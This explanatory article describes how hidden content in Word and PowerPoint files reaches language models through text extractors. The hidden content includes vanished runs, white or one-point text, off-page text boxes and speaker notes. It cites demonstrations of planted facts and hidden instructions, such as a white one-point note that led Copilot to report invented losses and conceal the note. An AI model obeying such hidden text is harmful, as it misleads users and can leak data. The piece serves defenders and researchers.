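# Hidden content in Word and PowerPoint files as a prompt injection channel

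## How a Word or PowerPoint file reaches a language model

A Word or PowerPoint file can hold text that never appears on the page or slide. Most of it has ordinary uses. It includes passages marked as hidden, sentences deleted while change tracking was on, speaker notes, and descriptions of pictures for blind readers. A person who opens the file may see none of this text, but an AI assistant often receives much of it. Assistants usually work from text extracted by separate software, which often includes the text that isn't visible. Whoever wrote the file can therefore give a language model text that the user has never read. That text may be a false statement, which the model repeats as part of the document, or an instruction, which the model may carry out.

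People routinely give Word and PowerPoint files to chatbots. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites a Pew survey of American workers who use AI chatbots on the job, in which 40% had used them to summarise information from documents and about half had used them to draft or edit documents.

### Parts and relationships

Since Office 2007, Word and PowerPoint have saved files by default in a format called Office Open XML, or OOXML, which has the extensions .docx and .pptx. An OOXML file is a ZIP archive, and any ZIP viewer will open it, as Microsoft's *About the Open XML SDK for Office* points out. Inside are many small files, most of them in XML, a text format that wraps content in named tags. Each file inside the archive is a *part*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, list the parts of a real .docx; with a few optional parts added, a typical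 one looks like this:

```
report.docx
  [Content_Types].xml            type of each part
  _rels/.rels                    links from the package to its parts
  docProps/core.xml              title, author, dates
  word/document.xml              body text
  word/styles.xml                named styles
  word/footer1.xml               footer
  word/footnotes.xml             footnotes
  word/comments.xml              comments
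  word/_rels/document.xml.rels   links from the body to other parts
```

The files ending in .rels record *relationships*, which are pointers from one part to another. Word normally saves the body as word/document.xml, but the Apache OpenOffice Wiki's *OOXML/WordProcessingML* warns programmers to find the body through the relationships rather than rely on that name.

Word's format divides text into regions that Microsoft's *Structure of a WordprocessingML document* calls stories: the main story, headers, footers, footnotes, endnotes, comments, text boxes and a few others. A valid document needs only the main story, so a program that reads only that story will open every valid Word file without an error but miss anything in the others.

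PowerPoint spreads its text more widely, since every slide has a part of its own. Speaker notes and comments have separate parts too, one for each slide that needs them:

```
talk.pptx
  [Content_Types].xml
  _rels/.rels
  ppt/presentation.xml                  list of slides
  ppt/_rels/presentation.xml.rels
  ppt/slides/slide1.xml                 text and shapes of slide 1
  ppt/slides/_rels/slide1.xml.rels      links from slide 1
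  ppt/notesSlides/notesSlide1.xml       speaker notes for slide 1
  ppt/comments/comment1.xml             comments on slide 1
  ppt/slideLayouts/slideLayout1.xml
  ppt/slideMasters/slideMaster1.xml     objects repeated on many slides
```

Microsoft's *Structure of a PresentationML Document* shows a slide linked to its notes by a single line in the slide's relationship file, which points to notesSlide1.xml. Software that reads only slide1.xml without following this link misses the notes, which are stored as ordinary text in a part structured much like a slide.

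### Runs

Within a part, text sits in *runs*. Microsoft's *Working with runs* quotes the OOXML standard, which defines a run as "a region of text with a common set of properties". In Word's markup the tag `w:p` opens a paragraph, `w:r` a run, `w:rPr` the run's properties and `w:t` the words themselves. The properties cover bold, colour, font size and so on, and one of them controls whether the text is visible at all. Here is a paragraph of two runs:

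```
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">The library opens at nine. </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>The garden has a pond.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The element `w:vanish` is Word's hidden-text setting, so Word shows the sentence about the library and hides the one about the garden. Both sentences are stored as plain text inside `w:t`. A program that collects the contents of every `w:t` and skips `w:rPr` therefore returns them together, with nothing to mark the garden sentence as hidden. A named style in word/styles.xml can also hide a run, in which case the run has no `w:vanish` of its own.

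PowerPoint builds its text the same way, with `a:r`, `a:rPr` and `a:t`. Its runs sit inside shapes, and each shape has coordinates on the slide. A shape can contain text even if it lies entirely outside the slide.

### Two routes out of one file

Suppose that the paragraph above is the whole body of a file named notice.docx, and that the footer reads "Closed on Mondays."

When a person opens notice.docx, Word follows the relationships from the body to the styles and the footer, works out the formatting of each run, leaves out the hidden run, and lays out the page. The person sees that the library opens at nine and closes on Mondays.

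When the same person uploads notice.docx to an assistant, the file usually goes first to an *extractor*, software that turns a file into plain text or Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks) for a language model. Examples are python-docx, a library for Word files, and markitdown, Microsoft's open-source converter. The extractor unzips the archive, opens some of the parts, and joins up the text it finds in their XML, without rendering the page. If it reads only the body and ignores `w:vanish`, as Li found python-docx does by default, the model receives "The library opens at nine. The garden has a pond." This text includes a sentence that the person never saw and omits one that the person did see.

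Li breaks the extractor's work into three decisions. *Selection* determines which parts and elements to include and which count as visible. *Interpretation* determines whether to apply display rules, which matters most in spreadsheets, where a cell may store one number and show another. *Serialization* puts content from a two-dimensional page or slide into a single sequence. The OOXML specification runs to more than 5,000 pages and defines most display rules, but it gives no reading order for the shapes on a slide, so each extractor uses its own. Developers make these decisions for reasons that have little to do with security. Liu and colleagues write that extractors favour speed, portability or broad coverage of text over a faithful copy of what Office shows. The *ingestion path* is everything that happens to a file between upload and model, including which extractor, version and settings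 are used.

The comparison depends on what counts as the human's view. The *default view* is what Word or PowerPoint shows a person who opens the file and changes no settings. A *hidden channel* is any place in the file that can hold text that the default view does not show or that a reader cannot make out. Researchers apply these ideas differently. Li takes the print layout in Word and the slide show in PowerPoint as the human view, so speaker notes and hidden slides count as unseen. Liu and colleagues take the editing window, and they leave speaker notes out of their catalogue because PowerPoint displays notes in a separate visible area. They also exclude white text on a white page because Word still draws the letters, whereas Li's proposed defence treats such text as invisible. The two studies' counts of hidden channels are therefore not directly comparable.

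Software can also render each page or slide as an image for a model that accepts images. Hidden runs don't appear in the image, so the model's input is much closer to what a person sees. This route is slower and more expensive than extracting text. Li estimates that text extraction costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering a document and reading the images, and the gap widens with every added page. In his timings, markitdown took 63 milliseconds per document, while a tool that rendered each file in more than one program and had a model read the images took about 12 seconds. Text extraction remains the usual route for Office files, even where a vendor uses images for other formats. According to OpenAI's developer guide *File inputs*, its programming interface sends the model both text and page images for a PDF, but only text for a .docx or .pptx.

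### Indirect prompt injection

Microsoft, which makes Word and its built-in Copilot assistant, describes indirect prompt injection as a technique in which an attacker controls or influences a model's output by injecting text "that the LLM misinterprets as legitimate instructions". The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection and types the text, whereas in the indirect kind the user is the victim and the attacker's text is inside something the user asked the model to process, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

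According to Microsoft, an application joins the outside text to the user's request and passes the combined text to the model. If the outside text contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, and the injection then succeeds. Microsoft mentions white text on a white background as one way to hide the instruction from the user, but an injection does not need to be hidden or use a special format; a plain .txt file can carry one. OOXML adds many places to hide the text.

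The joining step makes prompt injection hard to prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the data can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the user's question and the document's text. Developers can put markers around the document or train the model to give the user's words priority, and both measures make a successful attack less likely. In David C's view, they impose a distinction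 on a technology that does not contain it, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Nobody has yet built an equivalent that works in general for language models, partly because mixing instructions with data is useful. A user who uploads a form and asks for help with it wants the model to take directions like "Sign and return by Friday" into account. The model has to infer from the wording and the setting which instructions describe the user's situation and which try to change the model's task.

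### Planted facts and hidden instructions

Some attacks through hidden text fall outside Microsoft's definition. David C uses the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate might add hidden text that directs the model to approve the application. This is a *hidden instruction*, which tells the model to do something its user did not ask for. Another candidate might use the same hidden font to list a degree she never earned. This is a *planted fact*, a false statement for the model to report as part of the document, and it contains no instruction.

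A planted fact only has to reach the model. Once the extractor has passed on the false degree, a model that works properly will list it among the candidate's qualifications. A hidden instruction works only if the model also follows it, which depends on the model, its training and the wording of the attack.

Li tested delivery in isolation. He hid in a compliance report the false claim that a company held a SOC 2 Type II certification, an outside audit of security controls. He extracted the report's text with markitdown and gave it to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, with a question about the company's certifications. All three models affirmed the certification in all ten trials. Given a clean copy of the report, all three answered that it mentioned none. The prompt told the models to use only the extracted text, so they could not check the claim elsewhere, and the result shows that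 the false answer came from that text rather than from a reasoning error. The main test used a single document of this type. Li then made 28 more, seven with hidden statements and the others with related tricks, and the same models gave the misleading answer in all 84 cases.

The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Filters that search for commands, and models trained to ignore commands inside documents, don't stop a false claim about a certification, because it contains no command. Li makes this point when he separates his attacks from prompt injection, although he calls any place that is invisible to people but reaches the model an "injection" channel, whether or not the text there contains a command. Liu and colleagues, who also study false facts, call theirs "traps".

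Hidden instructions can do more harm than planted facts. Microsoft lists stealing the user's data, for example through a link or image address that sends it to the attacker's server, and acting in the user's name, such as by sending email. It uses the word "vulnerability" only for injections with this kind of security impact, so a planted fact that only distorts a summary might not qualify, even if someone signs a contract because of it.

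### What the attacker controls

Li and Liu and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker. This person writes or alters the file but has no control over anything else, including the extractor, the model, the application and the user's question. The attacker may not even know which extractor the target uses. The file can reach the target through email attachments, shared drives or online template collections.

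The file is valid because it uses only features that the OOXML standard defines, and it opens in Word or PowerPoint without a repair message. It contains no macros, the small programs that Office files can carry, so a malware scanner has no code to find. Word files with macros have a separate extension, .docm. Liu and colleagues built 210 test files, and Microsoft's validation tool reported no errors in any of them. They also opened each file in Office and confirmed that the planted content did not show.

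The human in this threat model reads the file without switching on hidden text or unzipping the archive. A reader who compared the assistant's answer with the page could often catch a planted fact. Li explains that this comparison may never happen, because the person who checks the file may not be the person who asks the AI. For example, a manager may approve a report that a colleague later has summarised, or a recruiter may read the model's scores and open only the highest-scoring CVs. If a company loads the file into a searchable collection that an assistant uses to answer questions, the false statement can reach employees who do not know the file exists.

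## What extraction tools keep and what they drop

In the notice.docx example, python-docx returned a hidden sentence and missed a visible footer. Another extractor might have made different mistakes, because each tool's developers decide which parts of the file to read, whether to apply Word's display rules, and in what order to output the text. Two 2026 studies measured the effect of these decisions. Liu and colleagues started from the OOXML specification and looked for valid markup that makes Office and an extractor disagree, while Li started from the extractors and looked for the places in a file from which they return text. In both studies, every Word extractor returned at least some text that Word hides, and the tools that read the most also returned the most hidden text.

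### Searching the specification

The OOXML standard comes as prose and as schemas, which are machine-readable grammars that list what each element may contain. Liu and colleagues indexed both, added Microsoft's extensions, and split the index into 23 chunks. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, go through each chunk element by element. Wherever the model found markup that might make Office display one thing and an extractor return another, it wrote a record with the relevant sentence of the specification and a guess at the two outputs. Merging records about the same passage left 639.

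The specification defines what markup means, but software may not follow it, so the researchers tried to build a test file for every record. For each one, a model wrote a short Python program to produce the smallest file containing the markup. The file held one marker word where Office should display it and a second where only an extractor should find it. The model produced a working file for 542 of the 639 records within three attempts.

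Each file then had to pass two tests. In Microsoft Office, it had to show the first marker but not the second. A multimodal model checked this from a screenshot, and 412 files passed. At least one of 13 extraction tools then had to return the second marker, which left 163 files. The researchers removed 104 duplicates and 38 out-of-scope cases, leaving 21 constructions, of which 12 were for Excel, eight for Word and one for PowerPoint.

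The 13 tools include single-format libraries, such as python-docx and python-pptx, and general converters, such as pandoc and Apache Tika. They also include markitdown, Unstructured and Docling, which many developers use to prepare documents for language models. Nine read Word files and six read PowerPoint files.

### Tracing marker strings through the tools

An extractor can return text only from elements that its code looks up, so Li began with the source code. An ordinary search of that code fails for some libraries, because they declare element names in one place and read the elements elsewhere through object properties that don't mention those names. A generic analysis of python-pptx found only two elements. After Li modelled the declarations, the analysis found that the library can read 179 elements and 67 attributes. For python-docx, it found 122 elements and 58 attributes.

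A tool may read an element without including its text in the output, so Li built files with a unique marker string in each location he wanted to test, ran ten extractors on them through their default text-extraction interfaces, and searched the output for the strings. He also recorded whether a person would see the text in each location in the default view.

In 19 channels (ten in PowerPoint, five in Excel and four in Word), at least one extractor returned text that a reader doesn't see. In 12 others (eight in Word, three in Excel and one in PowerPoint), at least one extractor dropped text that a reader does see. All ten extractors made at least one of these errors.

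Li reports ten PowerPoint channels, while Liu and colleagues report one. Much of the difference probably comes from what each used as the human view, which was the slide show for Li and the editing window for Liu and colleagues.

### Ordinary content, attributes and alternate branches

The *reach* of a hidden channel is the share of tested extractors that emit its text. Across the 21 constructions of Liu and colleagues, reach fell into two groups. Fourteen constructions reached between 67% and 100% of the tools that handle the format, seven reached between 11% and 33%, and none fell in between. The difference lies in where the file keeps the text. Here is the same harmless sentence in three places in a Word file, with the surrounding markup cut:

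```
<!-- ordinary content -->
<w:t>The garden has a pond.</w:t>

<!-- attribute of a picture -->
<wp:docPr id="1" name="Picture 1" descr="The garden has a pond."/>

<!-- alternate branch -->
<mc:AlternateContent>
  <mc:Choice Requires="wps"> ... </mc:Choice>
  <mc:Fallback>
    ... <w:t>The garden has a pond.</w:t> ...
  </mc:Fallback>
</mc:AlternateContent>
```

The first form is ordinary text inside a run, and all nine Word tools returned it even when the run was marked as hidden. In the second form, the sentence is an attribute, a value written inside a tag, so a program that collects only the text between tags misses it. Picture descriptions are stored this way, and two of the nine tools returned them.

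The third form, used for compatibility, lets a file hold one version of an object for newer software and a fallback for older software. Word displays the version it supports. An extractor that ignores the wrapper around these versions may return text from one that Word skipped. Three tools returned text from a skipped fallback. Two of them, docx2txt and Apple's textutil, also returned text from a version for newer software (a "choice" branch) whose requirements Word did not meet.

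The one PowerPoint construction, a shape with its visibility switched off, holds ordinary text, and five of the six PowerPoint tools returned it.

The choice of extractor matters more for Word than for Excel. Spreadsheets keep visible and hidden cells in the same grid, so most tools return both. Word spreads its text over attributes, branches and separate stories. The hidden run was the only hidden content that all four Word-capable tools Liu and colleagues class as native extractors (python-docx, docx2txt, pandoc and textutil) returned.

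### Why wide coverage exposes more hidden text

A tool designed to lose as little text as possible reads more of the file. It extracts footers and text boxes that a reader would want, but also picture descriptions, boxes placed off the page, and unused branches. The output is flat text, which usually doesn't record where each sentence came from. To leave out the hidden text, the developer would have to write code for each display rule, and most of the tested tools lack much of that code.

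The table below compares the five tools that appear in both studies and read Word files. The two studies include different channels in their denominators.

| Tool | Hidden Word constructions emitted, of 8 (Liu and colleagues) | Unseen Word channels emitted, of 4 (Li) | Visible Word channels dropped, of 8 (Li) | Unseen PowerPoint channels emitted, of 10 (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| python-docx | 1 | 1 | 6 | does not read PowerPoint |
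| Unstructured | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Docling | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| markitdown | 6 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Apache Tika | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

In Li's counts for Word, the tools that dropped less visible text generally returned more hidden text. Python-docx and Unstructured each returned one of the four hidden channels but dropped six visible ones, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Tika returned three hidden channels and dropped only one visible one. No tool did well on both measures. Tika covered the most channels on Li's Word list, and markitdown covered the most on Liu and colleagues' list, so a ranking of tools depends on which channels the tester chose.

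The PowerPoint tools don't show the same trade-off. None of the five in Li's test dropped more than one visible channel, yet Docling returned four unseen channels and markitdown returned nine. On the channels Li tested, a developer could switch from markitdown to Docling and get fewer than half as many unseen channels, without losing any more visible ones.

Liu and colleagues separate coverage (how much of the text a tool recovers) from fidelity (how closely its output matches what Office shows). A tool with low coverage can look safe merely because it skips much of the document, and even a narrow tool like python-docx returns hidden runs. Agreement between tools is not evidence of fidelity either. All nine Word tools returned the hidden run, so comparing the output of any two would not reveal the problem.

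Dropped text can mislead a model even when the file contains no false statements. Li made a pump manual that listed a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi in a footer visible on every page. He gave markitdown's extraction to the three models from his certification test and asked them for the limit. All three replied "not stated" in all ten trials, and they all gave the correct figure when Li moved the limit into the body.

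### Display rules, word boundaries and reading order

Extraction tools apply display rules unevenly. Excel can store 1,000,000 and show it as $1,000, and Tika was the only one of seven spreadsheet extractors that returned the displayed figure. Yet Tika also returned hidden text runs from Word files. LibreOffice, an office suite that Liu and colleagues ran as a text converter, left out the hidden PowerPoint shape and the off-page text box in Word but, like Tika, returned the hidden text run.

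Because of how extractors join runs, a very short piece of hidden text can change the meaning of a visible word. Word often splits a word across several runs during editing, so an extractor has to put the pieces back together. Li split "unauthorized" into "un" and "authorized", and all six Word extractors in his test joined them without a space. If the run containing "un" is hidden, the page shows "authorized" but the model receives "unauthorized". A filter that looks for suspicious sentences in the extracted text would miss the change, because "unauthorized" is an ordinary English word.

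Li tested reading order with a slide of four text boxes in two rows, A and B above C and D. He raised the right-hand box in each row slightly and stored the boxes in a scrambled order. Docling returned A, B, C, D, the order in which a person would read them. Python-pptx and Tika followed the order in the XML and returned C, A, D, B. Markitdown and Unstructured sorted the boxes by exact vertical position, so the raised box came first in each row and they returned B, A, D, C.

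An attacker can use this to reverse a sentence without hiding anything. In Li's example, three boxes side by side read "Contractor indemnifies Client", so the contractor covers the client's losses. The file lists the boxes from right to left, and each box sits one coordinate unit higher than its left neighbour, a difference of far less than a pixel. Both rules then give the model "Client indemnifies Contractor", which puts the obligation on the wrong party.

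### Versions and settings

Knowing which extractor is used isn't enough to predict what a model receives, because the output can change between versions. Liu and colleagues ran two releases of pandoc on Word files with a text box placed off the page. Version 3.8.3 missed the box in every sample, while version 3.10 always returned it. A company that upgraded from 3.8.3 to 3.10 would have begun passing such boxes to its model without changing its own code.

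A tool's settings also affect what it keeps. Pandoc dropped the address behind a hyperlink when it wrote plain text but included it when it wrote Markdown, the format developers usually want for a language model. An attacker can put misleading text in that address while keeping the link's visible wording accurate.

The studies differ on text boxes. Liu and colleagues found that markitdown 0.1.6 returned the text of an off-page box in Word, whereas Li reports that markitdown omitted a floating text box from a paragraph. The studies may have used different versions of markitdown, or the boxes may have used different markup. Markitdown did return text from fallback branches, so a box stored in both branches could get through that way, while a box without a fallback would not. Neither study tests this explanation. Developers who need to know whether markitdown extracts text boxes should run a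 marker file through the exact version and settings they use.

### What the two lists leave out

Neither list is complete. Besides white text and speaker notes, Liu and colleagues left out extremely small text and text covered by another object. Their definition of what a reader sees excludes such text, which is not evidence that extractors ignore it. An extractor that skips formatting treats white text the same as black text.

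The list includes a construction only if one of the 13 tools returned its text, so it would miss a channel that only a commercial service reads. It also leaves out the 97 records without a working test file and anything the language model overlooked in the specification, so the figure of 21 is best read as a minimum.

Li also describes his measurement as incomplete. He tested ten open-source extractors, and commercial assistants may use others that behave differently. He did not cover the older .doc and .ppt formats or encrypted files. He ran each tool with its default interface, so his counts don't show what a developer could expose or suppress by changing the settings.

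### Which tools applications use by default

Few developers compare extractors channel by channel. Many use whatever their framework loads by default, so Liu and colleagues surveyed the defaults in sixteen popular open-source projects for building AI agents and document search. For each project they fixed one version of the source code in July 2026 and followed its imports to the library that turns Office files into text. The Word routes lead to five libraries:

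| Word extractor | Projects that use it by default | Hidden Word constructions it emitted, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| python-docx | Dify, RAGFlow, CrewAI, Haystack, R2R, Verba | 1 |
| docx2txt | LangChain, LlamaIndex, Embedchain, Quivr | 5 |
| markitdown | AutoGen, GraphRAG, PrivateGPT, Onyx | 6 |
| Unstructured | Kotaemon | 1 |
| Apache Tika | txtai | 3 |

Dify and LangChain, the two projects with the most GitHub stars, are in different rows. By this measure, the same Word file could expose one construction through Dify and five through LangChain. A project whose Word extractor returns few of these constructions may still extract many from PowerPoint. Haystack, RAGFlow and R2R use python-docx for Word and python-pptx for slides, and python-pptx returned seven of Li's ten unseen PowerPoint channels.

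The survey traced code paths but did not run the sixteen applications, which may pin other versions, pass other settings or clean the text afterwards. It also didn't measure how many companies keep the defaults. It does show that a change to one library can affect several products. If markitdown's developers made it skip hidden runs, four of the sixteen projects would gain the protection when they adopted the new version.

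In an earlier study, *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, presented at the AISec security workshop, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular loaders directly. They examined retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using matching passages from a searchable document collection. They wrote a toolkit with 19 techniques for tampering with documents, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios.

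That rate pools Word files with PDFs and web pages, so it is not an estimate for Word alone. Liu and colleagues count six of the techniques as applicable to Word. They describe their own study as broader because it adds PowerPoint and Excel and starts from the specification instead of a fixed set of tricks. However, Castagnaro and colleagues tested six complete RAG systems in addition to loaders, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants, and report high success rates on those systems.

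Their public code, the *PhantomText Toolkit*, divides the techniques into two families. Injection adds text that a reader cannot see, for example at a font size of zero or with Word's hidden-text setting. Obfuscation changes the characters of visible text, for example by inserting zero-width characters, which take up no space on the page, or by replacing letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. A reader sees a normal word, but an extractor that copies the characters faithfully returns a different string, which a search for the original word may miss. The lists by Li and by Liu and colleagues catalogue OOXML markup, so they don't cover obfuscation, which alters ordinary visible text.

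## Hidden-font text, white text and tiny text in Word

An author can hide words in a Word document without special software. Ticking the Hidden checkbox in Word's Font dialog removes the selected words from the page but leaves them in the file. An author can also colour the words white or shrink them to one point, in which case Word still draws them but readers overlook them. Extractors that ignore formatting return the text either way. The two methods differ mainly in how they can be detected, because Word records the first as an explicit setting and the second only as an unusual colour or size.

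### The hidden-text property

To hide a passage, an author selects it, presses Ctrl+D, ticks Hidden and clicks OK. Word then adds the element `w:vanish` to the properties of each run in the selection. The author can also put the element in a style and apply the style to the text:

```
<!-- word/styles.xml -->
<w:style w:type="character" w:styleId="EditorNote">
  <w:name w:val="Editor Note"/>
  <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
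</w:style>

<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:r>
  <w:rPr><w:rStyle w:val="EditorNote"/></w:rPr>
  <w:t>The garden has a pond.</w:t>
</w:r>
```

Word hides the sentence about the pond, although nothing in word/document.xml marks it as hidden. A program has to look up the style to learn that the sentence is hidden.

Styles also make the property harder to interpret. According to Microsoft's *Remove hidden text from a word processing document*, Hidden is a toggle property. On a run, `w:vanish` turns hiding on, or off if its value is "false". In a style, it flips the text's existing state. If a paragraph style hides text and the author then applies a character style that also contains `w:vanish`, the second flip cancels the first and the text is visible.

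The sample code on the same Microsoft page deletes hidden text by finding every `w:vanish` element in the document body and deleting the run that contains it. It doesn't look up styles, so it would miss the pond sentence above. It reads only the body, so it would also miss hidden text in a footer or footnote. And it doesn't check the element's value, so it would delete a visible run whose author had explicitly turned hiding off. A developer could fix all three faults by following the standard's rules, because the file contains everything needed to decide whether `w:vanish` applies to a run.

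### How a reader can reveal hidden text

Word has a setting for showing hidden text under File, Options, Display. According to Microsoft's *Word Options (Display)*, Word then marks the hidden words with a dotted underline. The ¶ button on the Home tab also shows hidden text, along with tabs, spaces and paragraph marks. According to a Microsoft support note for Word 2007, these display options apply only to the individual document. A reviewer therefore has to turn on hidden text separately in each file.

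Word doesn't print hidden text by default, so a reviewer who reads on paper doesn't see it. A separate option prints it, and according to Office Watch's *Hidden Text Printing options and workaround for Word*, this option applies to all documents, not only the open one. Someone who once turned it on to print their own notes could later print a stranger's file with its hidden sentences included. Those sentences would look like any other text, because Word doesn't print the dotted line that marks hidden text on screen.

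Hidden text has many innocent uses. Teachers hide answers under exam questions so that one file can produce both the question paper and the marking key. Writers leave themselves hidden notes, and Word applies hidden formatting to the markers it uses to build an index.

The two 2026 studies found different rates of hidden text. Li found it in 71 of 1,000 Word files (7%) from public government collections. Liu and colleagues searched 2,000 Word files from another public collection and found hidden runs in fewer than 2%. Neither study explains the gap, which may come from the collections or from the search rules. A company that blocked every file with hidden text would stop about one ordinary document in fourteen at Li's rate, but fewer than one in fifty at the lower rate.

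Microsoft's *WebHidden Class* quotes the standard, which says that a related element, `w:webHidden`, hides a run only when an application displays the document as a web page. Word adds it to the page numbers in a table of contents, since page numbers mean nothing on a web page. The text is still visible in Word's ordinary print layout, so the element is a poor way to hide text from a reader. A filter that treated `w:webHidden` like `w:vanish` would strip page numbers that the reader can see.

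### One paragraph, four runs

White and tiny text use the same kind of markup as any other formatting. The following paragraph has one plain run, one hidden run, one white run and one run in one-point type:

```
<w:p>
  <w:r>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">The museum opens at ten. </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:vanish/></w:rPr>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">The café sells tea. </w:t>
  </w:r>
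  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:color w:val="FFFFFF"/></w:rPr>
    <w:t xml:space="preserve">The roof is green. </w:t>
  </w:r>
  <w:r>
    <w:rPr><w:sz w:val="2"/></w:rPr>
    <w:t>The clock runs slow.</w:t>
  </w:r>
</w:p>
```

The element `w:sz` gives the font size in half-points, so the value 2 means one point. A person who opens the file in Word can read only "The museum opens at ten." A developer who asks python-docx for the text of the paragraph gets this:

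```
The museum opens at ten. The café sells tea. The roof is green. The clock runs slow.
```

Python-docx can also report the formatting of each run, but only if the developer's code asks for it:

| Sentence | What Word does | What python-docx can report about the run |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at ten. | draws it normally | no formatting of its own |
| The café sells tea. | leaves it out and closes the gap | hidden: true |
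| The roof is green. | draws it in white, which leaves a blank stretch | colour: FFFFFF |
| The clock runs slow. | draws it as a faint thin line | size: 1 point |

Word's setting for showing hidden text reveals only the sentence about the café, because the other two unseen sentences are not formatted as hidden. A reader can find them by selecting the whole paragraph, which highlights the blank stretch, or by changing all the text to black at a normal size.

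Making text both white and tiny avoids most of the gap that white text leaves at normal size and most of the mark that tiny text leaves in black. At 11 points, 300 words fill about 20 lines of an ordinary page. At one point, they fit on roughly two lines, whose combined height is less than that of one normal line.

### Why white and tiny text are harder to detect

A program can read the file to decide whether `w:vanish` applies to a run. To decide whether white text is visible, it has to know the background, which may come from the page colour, the shading of the paragraph or run, the fill of a table cell or text box, or a picture. The font colour may come from the run, a style or the document's colour theme.

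Many reports use white text on a dark background for the column titles of tables, so a filter that deleted all white text would remove those titles. Li's proposed defence compares the font colour with the page background, removing white text from a white page and keeping it on a coloured one. Li mentions only the page background, and a program that checked nothing else would still delete white column titles from a dark table row on a white page.

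The page colour specified in a Word file can mislead a program that checks for hidden text. Word shows the colour in print layout only if a setting in word/settings.xml turns it on, so a file may specify a dark page that the reader sees as white. Word also has a separate option for printing background colours, and when it is off, white text on a blue page is readable on screen but disappears on paper.

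Size raises a different problem, because no exact value separates small text from invisible text. Many contracts have legitimate footnotes in six-point type, so a filter's limit has to be lower than that. Word's Font dialog accepts nothing under one point, but an author who edits the XML can go lower. Li tried half-point text, and it got past both the part of his defence that reads the file's markup and a version of his second check that converts the document to PDF and reads the PDF's text. He didn't test tiny text on his actual second check, in which a model reads an image of the page.

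An application could convert every Word file to PDF before extracting the text, to try to exclude anything a reader can't see. The conversion should remove hidden-font text, because Word leaves it off the page by default. But it keeps white and tiny text, because Word draws those letters and the PDF stores them as text. Li's half-point run shows this for tiny text, and the same reasoning applies to white text.

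### Tests of white and tiny text

All nine Word tools returned the hidden run. Liu and colleagues left white and tiny text out of their study, but the result would probably be similar, since a tool that returns a run marked as hidden is unlikely to omit another because of its colour.

There is less direct evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Some of the false statements Li hid in his additional test files were in white text on a white page. Markitdown passed these to the models, which repeated them.

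In *Indirect Prompt Injection*, Repossi (2025) wrote a business report in Word and placed a short note in white one-point type between the subtitle and the summary. He used the note to instruct Microsoft Copilot to withhold the real figures, present a gloomy picture with invented ones and not mention the note. When he asked Copilot for the key details, it reported falling revenue and declining profit, the opposite of what was visible on the page. His post shows only one exchange and no comparison with a clean copy, so it doesn't establish how often the attack works. But the answer matched the note so closely that the hidden text almost certainly reached the model.

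Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a similar demonstration against ChatGPT. The researcher Bargury used Google Drive to share a document that looked like an official company policy on meetings but contained a 300-word hidden instruction in white one-point type. The description doesn't give the file format, so the case is better evidence about tiny white text than about Word files.

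Researchers have also used white text in a self-copying attack on Copilot in Word, and Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which white text in a Word manuscript changed the recommendations of chatbots acting as peer reviewers. In all of these cases, the tester checked whether a chosen trick worked on one assistant. Castagnaro and colleagues tested more widely, running hiding techniques that include text at or near zero size through five loaders. Their overall success rate combines all the techniques and three file formats, so it doesn't show how often white or tiny text succeeds in Word.

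### Text boxes placed off the page

Word lets an author place a text box at exact coordinates, and the coordinates may lie outside the page. The text in the box has ordinary formatting. Here is a harmless example with most of the markup cut:

```
<wp:anchor ...>
  <wp:positionH relativeFrom="page">
    <wp:posOffset>-9144000</wp:posOffset>
  </wp:positionH>
  ...
  <w:txbxContent>
    <w:p><w:r><w:t>The garden has a pond.</w:t></w:r></w:p>
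  </w:txbxContent>
</wp:anchor>
```

Word measures the offset in units of 1/914,400 of an inch, so this box starts ten inches left of the page's edge. The reader sees no box and no gap. The run has no `w:vanish` and its text is black and normal-sized, so a filter that checks only font formatting misses it.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, six of the nine Word tools returned the text of an off-page box (docx2txt, pandoc 3.10, textutil, markitdown, Apache Tika and Docling). Python-docx, Unstructured and LibreOffice did not. Python-docx and Unstructured also drop visible text boxes, and Li found text boxes in 12% of ordinary Word files. A company that chose python-docx to avoid off-page text would lose real content from about one document in eight.

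One lost word can change the meaning of a sentence. In an example from Li, a paragraph reads "the contract is valid", and a floating text box puts the word "not" between "is" and "valid". A person reads that the contract is not valid, but Markitdown and python-docx leave the box out, so the model reads that it is valid. Docling returns the word after the end of the paragraph, where it no longer clearly negates anything. Li adds that the box's position may vary between programs, so two people who open the same file may read different sentences.

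This makes text boxes harder to handle than hidden runs. An extractor can't keep them all or drop them all, and must compare each box's position with the edges of the page. Li's defence removes boxes far outside the page, where the comparison is easy, and sends boxes it can't place to the slower check that renders the page. Off-page boxes are also rare in ordinary files (Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 2% of their sample), so a warning for them would seldom flag an innocent document.

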